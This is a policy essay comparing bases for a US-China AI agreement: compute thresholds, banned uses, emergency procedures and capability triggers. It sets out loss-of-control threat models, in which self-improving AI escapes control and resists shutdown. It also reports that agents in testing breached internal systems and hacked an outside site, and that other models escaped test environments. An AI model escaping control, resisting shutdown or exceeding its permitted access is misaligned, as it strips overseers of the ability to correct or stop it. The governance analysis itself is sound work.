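# What a two-government AI agreement should rest on: compute thresholds, banned uses, emergency procedures or capability triggers

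## Four things two governments can agree on about AI

The most important bilateral agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would be between the United States and China, since companies in those two countries build most of the strongest models. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), which draws on Stanford University's annual AI Index, puts the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. A limit on only one country would leave the other free to build whatever both feared.

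The two governments could base an agreement on any of four things. A compute threshold takes effect at a stated amount of computing. A use prohibition forbids applying AI to a named purpose, whatever the model's size or ability. An emergency procedure sets out what each side does during or after a serious AI incident, such as warning the other. A capability trigger takes effect when someone finds that an AI system can do a specified dangerous thing. The choice among them determines what inspectors would look for, how early the agreement would start to matter, and which country would bear more of the burden.

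### How firmly a signature binds

Under international law, a written agreement between states is a treaty if they mean it to bind them legally, whatever its title. In American law, the word covers only agreements that the president can ratify once two-thirds of the senators present have consented. An executive agreement is equally binding under international law, but the president concludes it without that vote, relying on the powers of the office, an earlier treaty or an act of Congress. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed one of each on the same day in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty went to the Senate for a two-thirds vote, while the interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers went to both houses of Congress for simple majorities. In China the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties and important agreements, and the State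 Council, China's cabinet, approves lesser ones.

A leaders' statement creates no legal duty. A government that ignores one damages its reputation and faces whatever response the other side chooses. The next president can drop the statement without giving notice. Its advantage is speed, since two leaders can agree on a sentence at a summit without involving a legislature.

Legal force is easy to overrate, though, because a binding agreement mostly provides warning of a withdrawal and makes withdrawing more politically damaging. The United States lawfully left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving the six months' notice it required.

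### Compute, capability and checking

Developers train a model by running it over enormous amounts of text or other data and adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. All of this is arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition of two decimal numbers. For the usual kind of language model, engineers estimate the total with a short formula:

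C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The factor of six counts about two operations per parameter per token to produce a prediction, plus about four more to work out how to correct each parameter. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

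FLOP/s (FLOP per second) is a rate, and people often confuse it with FLOP, the total. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and reaches perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. Ten thousand H100s would train the model above in about 70 days, and twenty thousand would train it in about 35, using the same total compute. An agreement can cap a model's total training compute or the size of a computing cluster. The two caps have different effects, because a developer can reach a large total on a modest cluster by running it for longer.

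A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including dangerous things. To test whether a model can do AI research, for example, testers might give it an open research question, a budget of computing time and no human help, then compare its results with those of experienced researchers under the same conditions. Success is strong evidence that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the testers may have set the model up badly or the model may have performed below its ability.

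Verification is how one party checks that the other is complying. Methods range from satellite photographs of building sites to more intrusive ones, such as placing foreign inspectors inside data centres. A government's own declaration only gives the other side something to verify.

### One fear, four clauses

AI companies already use models to write code and run experiments. If a model could do all of this research, from proposing ideas to training its own successor, AI might improve faster than people could check it. One of the successors might pursue goals nobody gave it, copy itself onto outside computers and resist being shut down. Loss of control means any situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

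Some evidence suggests that both governments worry about this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for Washington in the talks, said in November 2026 that the two sides expected to compare ways of keeping human judgement in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account tied to China's state broadcaster, argued in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the governments must first settle which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. It also wanted prompt warnings whenever a model escapes. But officials have given other reasons for talking too. In May 2026, according to Fudan University, Bessent said the aim was to make sure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", which is a worry about criminals and terrorists. So the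 shared fear is best treated as a working assumption.

On that assumption, each basis yields a clause of one sentence. The numbers are only illustrations.

- Compute threshold: "Neither party shall carry out or permit the training of an AI system with more than 10²⁷ FLOP."
- Use prohibition: "Neither party shall use an AI system, or permit its use, to design and train another AI system unless a human has approved each training run."
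- Emergency procedure: "A party that learns that an AI system has escaped its operators' control shall warn the other party within 24 hours and report what it is doing to stop the system."
- Capability trigger: "When an agreed evaluation finds that an AI system can carry out AI research from start to finish without human help, the party in whose territory it was trained shall halt its use and further training until both parties have agreed on safeguards."

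The four kinds of agreement treat the same case differently. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half the permitted amount, and the model turns out to be capable of doing AI research on its own. The compute threshold does not apply, but the capability trigger does if somebody has run the evaluation. The use prohibition applies only once the laboratory uses the model to develop a successor, and a manager can comply with it by approving every run after a glance at the request. The emergency procedure requires nothing until the system has escaped control.

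### Five questions for any clause

Compute thresholds, capability triggers and emergency procedures take effect at different stages. A developer knows roughly how much computing a training run will take before it starts, so a compute threshold can prevent a model from being trained. A capability trigger requires a model to test, and by the time a test finds the capability, a thief could copy the model's parameters. An emergency procedure applies later still, after control has failed, when governments can only try to limit the damage.

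A compute threshold does not always track the danger. Somebody could train a model that only generates video with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would breach the threshold without bringing loss of control any nearer. Conversely, the laboratory with the smaller research model could stay under the threshold while bringing loss of control nearer. A capability trigger is defined by the danger itself, so its reliability depends on how good the test is.

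Some breaches are easier for the other government to observe than others. At the rates given above, performing 10²⁷ FLOP would take 100,000 H100s more than nine months and draw somewhat over 100 megawatts. That is hard to hide completely, though a party could spread the work over several sites. Only a company's own records would show whether a human really approved a training run. A government breaches the emergency procedure by staying silent, which from abroad looks the same as having nothing to report.

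The four options differ just as much in what each side gives up. A ceiling on compute most restricts the country that could have gone furthest above it. Under a capability trigger, both governments have to let a rival learn what their best models can do, and perhaps how they test them. A duty to warn is a light burden until there is something to report, but then it is a heavy one, because a government that warns its rival also has to admit that something has gone wrong on its own side.

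Finally, no court can force the United States or China to stop training a model if it breaches the agreement. In practice, the injured party can protest, impose its own penalties or suspend its side of the bargain, and the effect of suspension varies widely by clause. If one country breaks the compute threshold and the other responds by training above it too, they are back in the race the agreement was supposed to prevent. But a country that isn't warned of an accident gains little by withholding its own warnings, since it may need help with the next one.

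### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. A year later, Noelle Camp and Michael Bachman of Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, called the results "modest" in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). The largest advance they cited was in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. The talks lapsed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and Fudan University notes that the planned second round never reached the agenda.

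They revived when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI". Fudan University quotes this phrase in full and adds that neither side had disclosed an agenda. Some aggregator websites describe signed US–China AI "accords" from January and May 2026, but a January accord would predate even the decision to start a dialogue. Without a text from either government, neither accord deserves much credence.

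The first concrete arrangements came in September. On 20 September, economic officials discussed a communication channel for AI concerns, according to the AFP report *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (eNCA, 2026). China's commerce ministry then announced that the same round of trade talks had included a "first dialogue" on AI, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own statement of the results.

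The American and Chinese versions nearly match. Both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and an incident channel, a line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The White House wrote "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's preferred term, where Beijing wrote "AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both sentences about the next exchange, which "will occur by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. Only the American wording would have allowed a meeting in October.

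Those sentences set no compute threshold, ban no uses and name no capability that would trigger an obligation. They only outline an emergency procedure, and Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. They take the form of a leaders' statement. For military crises, the two sides went further and agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

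Two days after the Chinese statement, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was asked whether a bilateral dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide. He welcomed further exchanges with Washington but described the United Nations as the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). So China has not treated the talks with Washington as a substitute for wider rules.

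Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, noted that it was their third meeting of the year and expected a fourth at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. The public learned of the AI result the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026). An official's summary on television is a weaker record than the matching statements of September.

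It is unconfirmed whether the dialogue due in November took place. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times. He could have meant a meeting of officials alongside the summit or only a mention between the leaders. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the next dialogue as set for that month. Officials may have held it in the remaining week, counted the Shenzhen meeting as the promised exchange, or let the date pass.

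## The case for capability triggers

Washington and Beijing could agree to a capability trigger without agreeing on when AI will become dangerous. Suppose American officials expect a model that can do AI research unaided within two years, and Chinese officials expect none for fifteen. A ceiling on compute would restrict China immediately to guard against a danger its officials think is remote. With a trigger, the Americans would expect restrictions soon and the Chinese would expect only some testing for years, so both could sign the same text. Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, made this argument to the two governments in the South China Morning Post in 2025. He wanted Trump and Xi to sign a treaty that would restrict development only when models came too close to causing global threats. Neither country would then have to regulate alone and fear falling behind.

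Supporters like what the clause targets as much as when it takes effect, because it names the ability both governments fear. Until a model nears the threshold, companies in both countries can train and sell what they like. The governments pay for testers and inspections from the start, but this costs far less than capping a whole industry would.

A capability trigger should also stay useful for longer than a compute threshold. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so any FLOP figure in a treaty becomes outdated. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) collects proposals for international thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and cites two researchers who wanted regulators to revise such numbers as often as every couple of months. A trigger such as "able to carry out AI research from start to finish without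 human help" means the same thing whether the ability came from a longer training run, a better algorithm or more computing when the model is used. Testers would have to keep updating their tests, but the governments could leave the treaty text unchanged.

### The if-then form

Capability triggers grew out of "if-then commitments", which AI companies began making in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. If a model can do X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and must delay release, or development itself, until it does. Karnofsky called X a "tripwire capability".

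His example was advice on weapons. He imagined someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do this shouldn't even keep the model.

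Under a rule of the form "if X, then Y", where X is a capability and Y is the required protections, a company that has Y ready can continue, which gives it a reason to build the protections early. The rule works less well for loss of control. Y for weapons advice includes training models to refuse, monitoring users and securing the models' parameters, but nobody has a comparable list for a model that could do AI research alone. Mills, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), reported that researchers had found no technical solution for controlling the most advanced systems. Without an agreed Y, the rule becomes "if X, stop", and the stop lasts until somebody invents Y and both governments accept it.

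### What became of the companies' promises

By mid-2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level.

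Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. One executive told *TIME* that unilateral promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). The company argued that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky himself advocated the change and now thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was an error. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, the fourth revision in under five months. Anthropic's own list of revisions shows that the one in May changed a capability threshold.

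If-then promises have held up better at the point of release. In April 2026 Anthropic refused to release its Mythos model publicly until it had safeguards for the model's hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI's case is less clear. Under its framework as Karnofsky described it in 2024, the company could not develop a model further if the risk remained "critical" after safeguards. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company still planned a broad release, with the strongest cyber abilities limited at first to trusted testers. That is not necessarily a breach, since safeguards can reduce the remaining risk, but OpenAI was planning a staged release at a risk level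 that had once pointed to a halt in development.

Supporters of a two-government clause can cite this record as evidence for it. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because rivals had made no such promise, and a treaty would bind those rivals. Some of the leading Chinese developers had never made one. Axios reported that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba received failing marks on a safety index for publishing no safety framework. Karnofsky had warned in the Carnegie Endowment primer that voluntary promises would eventually need to be backed by regulation, and probably by international coordination. By September 2026, AI executives and researchers were urging governments to impose restraint on everyone, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

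Anthropic's decision can also be read as evidence against capability triggers. The company chose its own trigger and believed in it, yet abandoned it after two and a half years, as its models grew stronger. Governments would be tempted to do the same at the same point, with more at stake. Anthropic's stated reason supports the case for triggers, but it is also the most flattering reason the company could have given.

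### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, step by step

Scholefield, Martin and Barten turned the if-then form into a proposed treaty. They thought it would need both the United States and China to be effective, and they wanted it to cover military as well as civilian models. It would work like this:

1. The parties set a compute threshold. A developer may train a model above it, but only under oversight. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, choose the number and revise it. The proposal contains no figure of its own.

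2. The institutes, or other public bodies, test each such model during development, at intervals the institutes approve. They get access to the model's inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private auditors can check whether the developer guards the model against theft and manages risk competently.

3. The institutes decide whether the risk is unacceptable, whether it comes from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use. They may ask the developer for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk stays below a set level.

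4. If the institutes find the risk unacceptable, the governments make sure that development of that model pauses. Other models carry on.

The institutes therefore use compute only to choose which companies to examine, and a company has to stop only if its model is judged too dangerous. That judgement is broader than a strict capability trigger, since a model with an alarming ability might pass if its safeguards are excellent, while a weaker model might fail if the company is careless. The flexibility is useful, but it gives two suspicious governments more to argue about than a named ability would.

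Scholefield and colleagues also left a gap in the third and fourth steps. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, yet the pause follows only if they "determine" that it does. The proposal doesn't say what happens when an institute is unconvinced but can't show that the model is dangerous, which could easily become the usual case. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent months examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with unusually deep access to the company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) still found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. If doubt were enough to require a pause, a Chinese institute could halt the best American models simply by declining to be convinced. But if models could proceed despite doubt, the clause would often have no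 effect until the evidence was overwhelming.

The proposal includes no voting rule for disagreements between the institutes and no condition for lifting a pause. When the proposal was written, China had no official safety institute, though five Chinese bodies together did similar work. A two-country version would have to settle all of this before anyone tested a model.

### Finding out too late

The main objection to capability triggers is that a test can find the forbidden ability only once the developer has the model and can start using it. Supporters have several replies.

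One option is to test models while they are still being trained. A large training run takes months, and developers save copies of the model as they go. Testers can examine each copy and watch an ability grow, which is why the Conditional AI Safety Treaty includes evaluations during development. This helps, but Karnofsky pointed out that further tuning or better tools can later bring out an ability that a model seemed to lack.

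Governments could also act on forecasts. OpenAI's early framework tightened security when the company reached a given risk level or forecast that it would. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration because of what it expected from future models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic counts the threshold as met when it observes or expects capabilities to advance twice as fast as the best sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is a plausible cause. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, observed that a document from the day before the declaration had concluded, with some uncertainty, that Anthropic's newest released model did not meet the threshold. A developer can therefore activate a trigger before it has the model that would meet it.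 But a forecast can still come late. Four days before the declaration, Cotra, who works at METR, had concluded from an assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

The most practical reply is to set the trigger below the dangerous level of capability, leaving a gap that Karnofsky called a "buffer". The necessary size of this buffer can partly be calculated.

### How far below the danger line

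Let D stand here for the number of months in which capability doubles, T for the months between tests, and R for the months between a test that finds the ability and an actual halt. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the trigger on the day of a test. The developer improves it for T months until the next test, and for another R months while officials confirm the result, tell the other government and order the halt. Capability grows over that time by a factor of 2^((T + R)/D). To keep the final model under the dangerous level, the governments must set the trigger at this fraction of it:

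trigger ÷ dangerous level = 2^(−(T + R)/D)

If tests run every three months, a response takes three months and capability doubles every four months, capability can double 1.5 times in the six months it takes to test and respond. The trigger therefore sits at 2^−1.5, or about 35 percent, of the dangerous level.

This calculation requires a scale on which doubling is meaningful. One such scale is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If the danger began at 100-hour tasks, the trigger in this example would be 35 hours.

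METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at about seven months for the period from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic found capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That finding is only a rough guide to the doubling time, because it rests on a broader index of ability than the time horizon. If the doubling time has also halved, it is now about three and a half months, and the trigger drops to 30 percent.

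| Doubling time | Trigger level if T = 3 and R = 3 | Trigger level if T = 1 and R = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2019–2025 trend) | 55% | 82% |
| 5.4 months (1.3 times as fast) | 46% | 77% |
| 4 months (the example above) | 35% | 71% |
| 3.5 months (twice as fast) | 30% | 67% |
| 2.3 months (three times as fast) | 17% | 55% |

Negotiators can't do much about D, but they do control T and R. Monthly tests and a one-month response would raise the trigger from 30 percent to 67 percent, so many harmless models would no longer set it off. The response time is probably harder to shorten than the testing interval, because two governments that have never halted a training run would be working out the procedure during a crisis. It would help to prepare in advance, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes. The paper calls for states to build an "Off Switch", meaning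 the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping AI development together. Barnett and Scher favour an eventual halt, but the machinery would be just as useful to governments that hope never to need it.

A trigger at 30 percent is less drastic than it sounds, because it takes effect at most T + R months before the danger would have arrived, here six months, whatever the doubling time. Measurement errors add to that lead time. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time hardly changed, but that the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. To be safe against an error of that size, a government has to divide 30 percent by 2.3, which lowers the trigger to 13 percent and brings the restriction forward by about another four months.

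The error could also run in the other direction and be much larger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google measured in their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the companies' figures are more accurate, a trigger based on benchmarks could stop models about five doublings of the horizon too early. Measurement may not improve either, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

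The formula also has a weakness, because it assumes that the doubling time, D, stays the same for six months. That is reasonable for most abilities but doubtful for AI research, where a model close to the line helps to build the next one. If the doubling time fell from 3.5 months to 1.75 halfway through the six months, the trigger would have to be set at 17 percent rather than 30.

Margins of this size weaken the claim that a trigger imposes no burden until the danger is near. In 2024 Karnofsky wrote that even the best models did not seem close to any proposed tripwire. A trigger set today at 13 or 30 percent of the ability to do AI research unaided might well apply to models that companies already use. The two governments would then be arguing about existing models, and whichever of them has those models would have to stop once it signed.

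### Why release is the wrong moment

Many existing safeguards apply when a company releases a model, but Mills's report, published by Axios on 24 November 2026, is a strong reason not to copy them in a treaty. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. They said these models had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to stop releasing the strongest future models and keep them for the companies' own use, in which case a trigger at release would never apply to them.

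These sources are anonymous, and some may hope to push their employers towards caution. But an Anthropic spokesperson made the narrower point on the record, telling Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company had already described a system it called Model 2, which appeared to be stronger than its best public model. Staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, and Anthropic had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

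Serious accidents have also happened before release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) recounts how, during testing, OpenAI's agents breached the company's internal systems and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and how Anthropic and Meta each reported similar escapes from test environments. Loss of control through automated AI research could also happen before release, since a company would use such a model on its own research first. Helen Toner, who heads a Georgetown University centre on technology and security and once sat on OpenAI's board, has suggested moving away from public release as the main safety check, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026).

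A capability trigger therefore has to apply during training and to a company's own use of its models, which makes compliance harder for the other government to monitor. Chinese testers can usually find a way to try a model that an American company has released, but they know about Model 2 only because Anthropic chose to describe it.

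## The case for training-compute thresholds

A compute threshold takes effect before a model exists, so it applies whether or not the developer plans to release the model. It also suits two governments that distrust each other, because each side's inspectors can work out how much computing the other's training runs use.

### Counting the operations

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, shows how the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D works in practice. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

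6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The formula leaves out some of the computation a model uses to relate distant parts of a long text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, includes it in a more detailed calculation and gets 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6 percent more than the formula's figure.

Inspectors can also count from the hardware, without knowing anything about the model's design:

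C = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × running time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice, usually between 20 and 60 percent when training language models. Meta reported about 31 million hours of H100 time for this model. At 40 percent utilisation, that comes to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 15 percent above the rule-of-thumb figure. According to Erben and colleagues, the two methods usually agree, and differ by at most a factor of two even when some inputs are guesses. A developer that wanted to understate its total would therefore have to falsify two sets of records and keep them consistent.

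N is the number of parameters a model uses for each token, which in many recent models is only some of the total. China's DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting every parameter would give a figure 18 times as large.

### From a filter to a ban

Erben and colleagues consider training compute useful because it roughly tracks capability, it tracks cost, developers know it before training, and outsiders can check it.

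There is good evidence that models trained with more compute are more capable in general. Across 231 language models, those with more training compute were clearly better at predicting the next word of a text. But compute is a poor guide to how well a model will do at any single task, and a developer can sometimes add a specific skill with very little compute.

Compute thresholds have a clearer advantage in timing. Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer can be confident, one to three weeks before the main training begins, that it will exceed a threshold. A developer might cross a capability threshold without meaning to, but it's hard to use ten times the planned compute by accident.

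Outside checking matters most when the parties are rivals. A cloud company or an inspector can count the chips used and the hours they ran without seeing the model's parameters or training data. A capability evaluation is more intrusive because the other side's testers have to work with the model itself.

A high threshold affects only the richest developers because compute is expensive. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, thought that very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, roughly the price of 10²⁶ FLOP, while many had spent more than $10 million. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was writing about regulation, where a tenfold change in the threshold determines whether a law applies to a few companies or many.

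These properties make a strong case for using compute as a filter. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call compute the most suitable metric currently available for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty uses it the same way. A ban needs more justification because it would keep a harmless model from everyone, whereas a filter would only delay the developer while the model is tested.

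### The MIRI draft

The most detailed case for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California that has warned for years that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. In November 2025 it published a full treaty text with commentary: Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its authors include Barnett and Scher, who had earlier proposed the "Off Switch". The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto the decisions of its technical body. The main limits are these:

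- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without telling the authorities.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. The technical body can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal, with possible exceptions for such things as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.
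- Above 10²³ FLOP, post-training is illegal. Post-training is further training after the main run, for example to improve a model's reasoning, and the draft applies the term to any new training of models that predate the agreement.
- Each government must move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities, open to inspectors, and register it within 120 days.

The cluster rule makes the other limits enforceable. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At peak speed, a cluster of that size would take a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. At a more realistic 40 percent utilisation, it would take 18 days and five years. A developer with an unregistered cluster of legal size would therefore struggle to train a prohibited model in a useful time.

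The lower limit on post-training addresses models that already exist. By the middle of 2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of their developers had published the parameters. Governments can't recall the published copies, so the draft lets people go on using them and bans only large improvements. The definitions leave a gap because they don't say whether successive runs on one model are added together. If each run counts separately, a developer could improve an old model in steps just under 10²² FLOP without needing approval for any of them.

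The draft also simplifies disputes. It presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so the accusing government doesn't have to prove what the model could do or what its developer wanted. An institute under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would have to show that the risk is unacceptable, which could take months.

### Why not limit capabilities directly?

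In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI writes, "Ideally, we would place thresholds directly on AI capabilities." But it thinks a capability test could come too late to contain the model, so it settled for compute as an imperfect substitute.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection to capability triggers. Testers can look only for the dangers they have thought of, and an advanced model might have others. A cap on compute restricts all of a model's abilities at once, including those nobody has a test for. The paper still includes a role for evaluations. If they show that models are starting to reach a given level of general ability with less compute, officials should lower the cap.

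Nobody knows, though, how many operations it takes to produce a dangerous model. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to small training runs, predict how well a larger model will guess the next word, but no reliable method turns that score into an estimate of the model's ability to do AI research. The formulas also assume that the algorithms and the quality of the data stay the same. MIRI thinks prediction might become possible after a halt, once algorithms and data had stopped improving, but not while both are improving quickly.

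It compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and concludes that the driver should brake hard. The draft therefore bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of that size costs around a million dollars and uses far less compute than the frontier models of 2025, which MIRI did not consider dangerous in the relevant sense. The margin also allows for delay, since MIRI expected an agreement to take one or two years to come into effect. MIRI used an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls to about a third each year. At that rate, a model trained at the cap after two years would be as capable as one that needed 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when MIRI chose the number.

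MIRI calls its choice of threshold a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to produce superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement begins. It is also betting that 10²² FLOP, the level below which nobody checks, will remain too little even if someone secretly finds better methods. This is a reason for caution, but someone who accepts it could just as well defend a threshold of 10²³ or 10²⁵ FLOP.

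### Why the proposed caps differ a thousandfold

Proposed caps on training compute vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives the figures for four proposals, including MIRI's. Two of the others set a much higher cap than MIRI's. One, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. The other, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), proposes to stop it while leaving room for less powerful AI. A fifth plan, Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control*, dates from 2023. The last column of the table assumes 10,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation.

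| Proposal | Ban on training above | Oversight starts at | Time to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²⁴ FLOP | no figure | 3 days |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | 29 days |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 8 years |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 8 years |

The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is the least firm, because their paper gives 10²⁵ only as an example of an initial ceiling. Andrea Miotti co-wrote plans at both ends of the range, which suggests that the threshold depends more on the rest of the plan than on any measurement of danger.

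Much of the gap comes from the caps' different purposes. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI well before it can automate AI research, so their cap has to be lower than the training compute of any system that might do so. Aguirre set his cap above the training compute of any existing system, as a backstop against runaway progress to superintelligence. He concedes that unless a cap is quite low, it is unlikely to prevent human-level AI capable of serious harm. His plan relies on licences and strict legal liability for developers to address that danger.

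The four properties also support caps at different levels. A high cap would be easier for inspectors to police because, as MIRI acknowledges, 100,000 chips doing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips doing 10²⁴. A high cap also affects only the richest companies, while a cap on runs costing a million dollars reaches start-ups and university laboratories. The only argument for a low cap is the margin of safety, and MIRI gave that priority.

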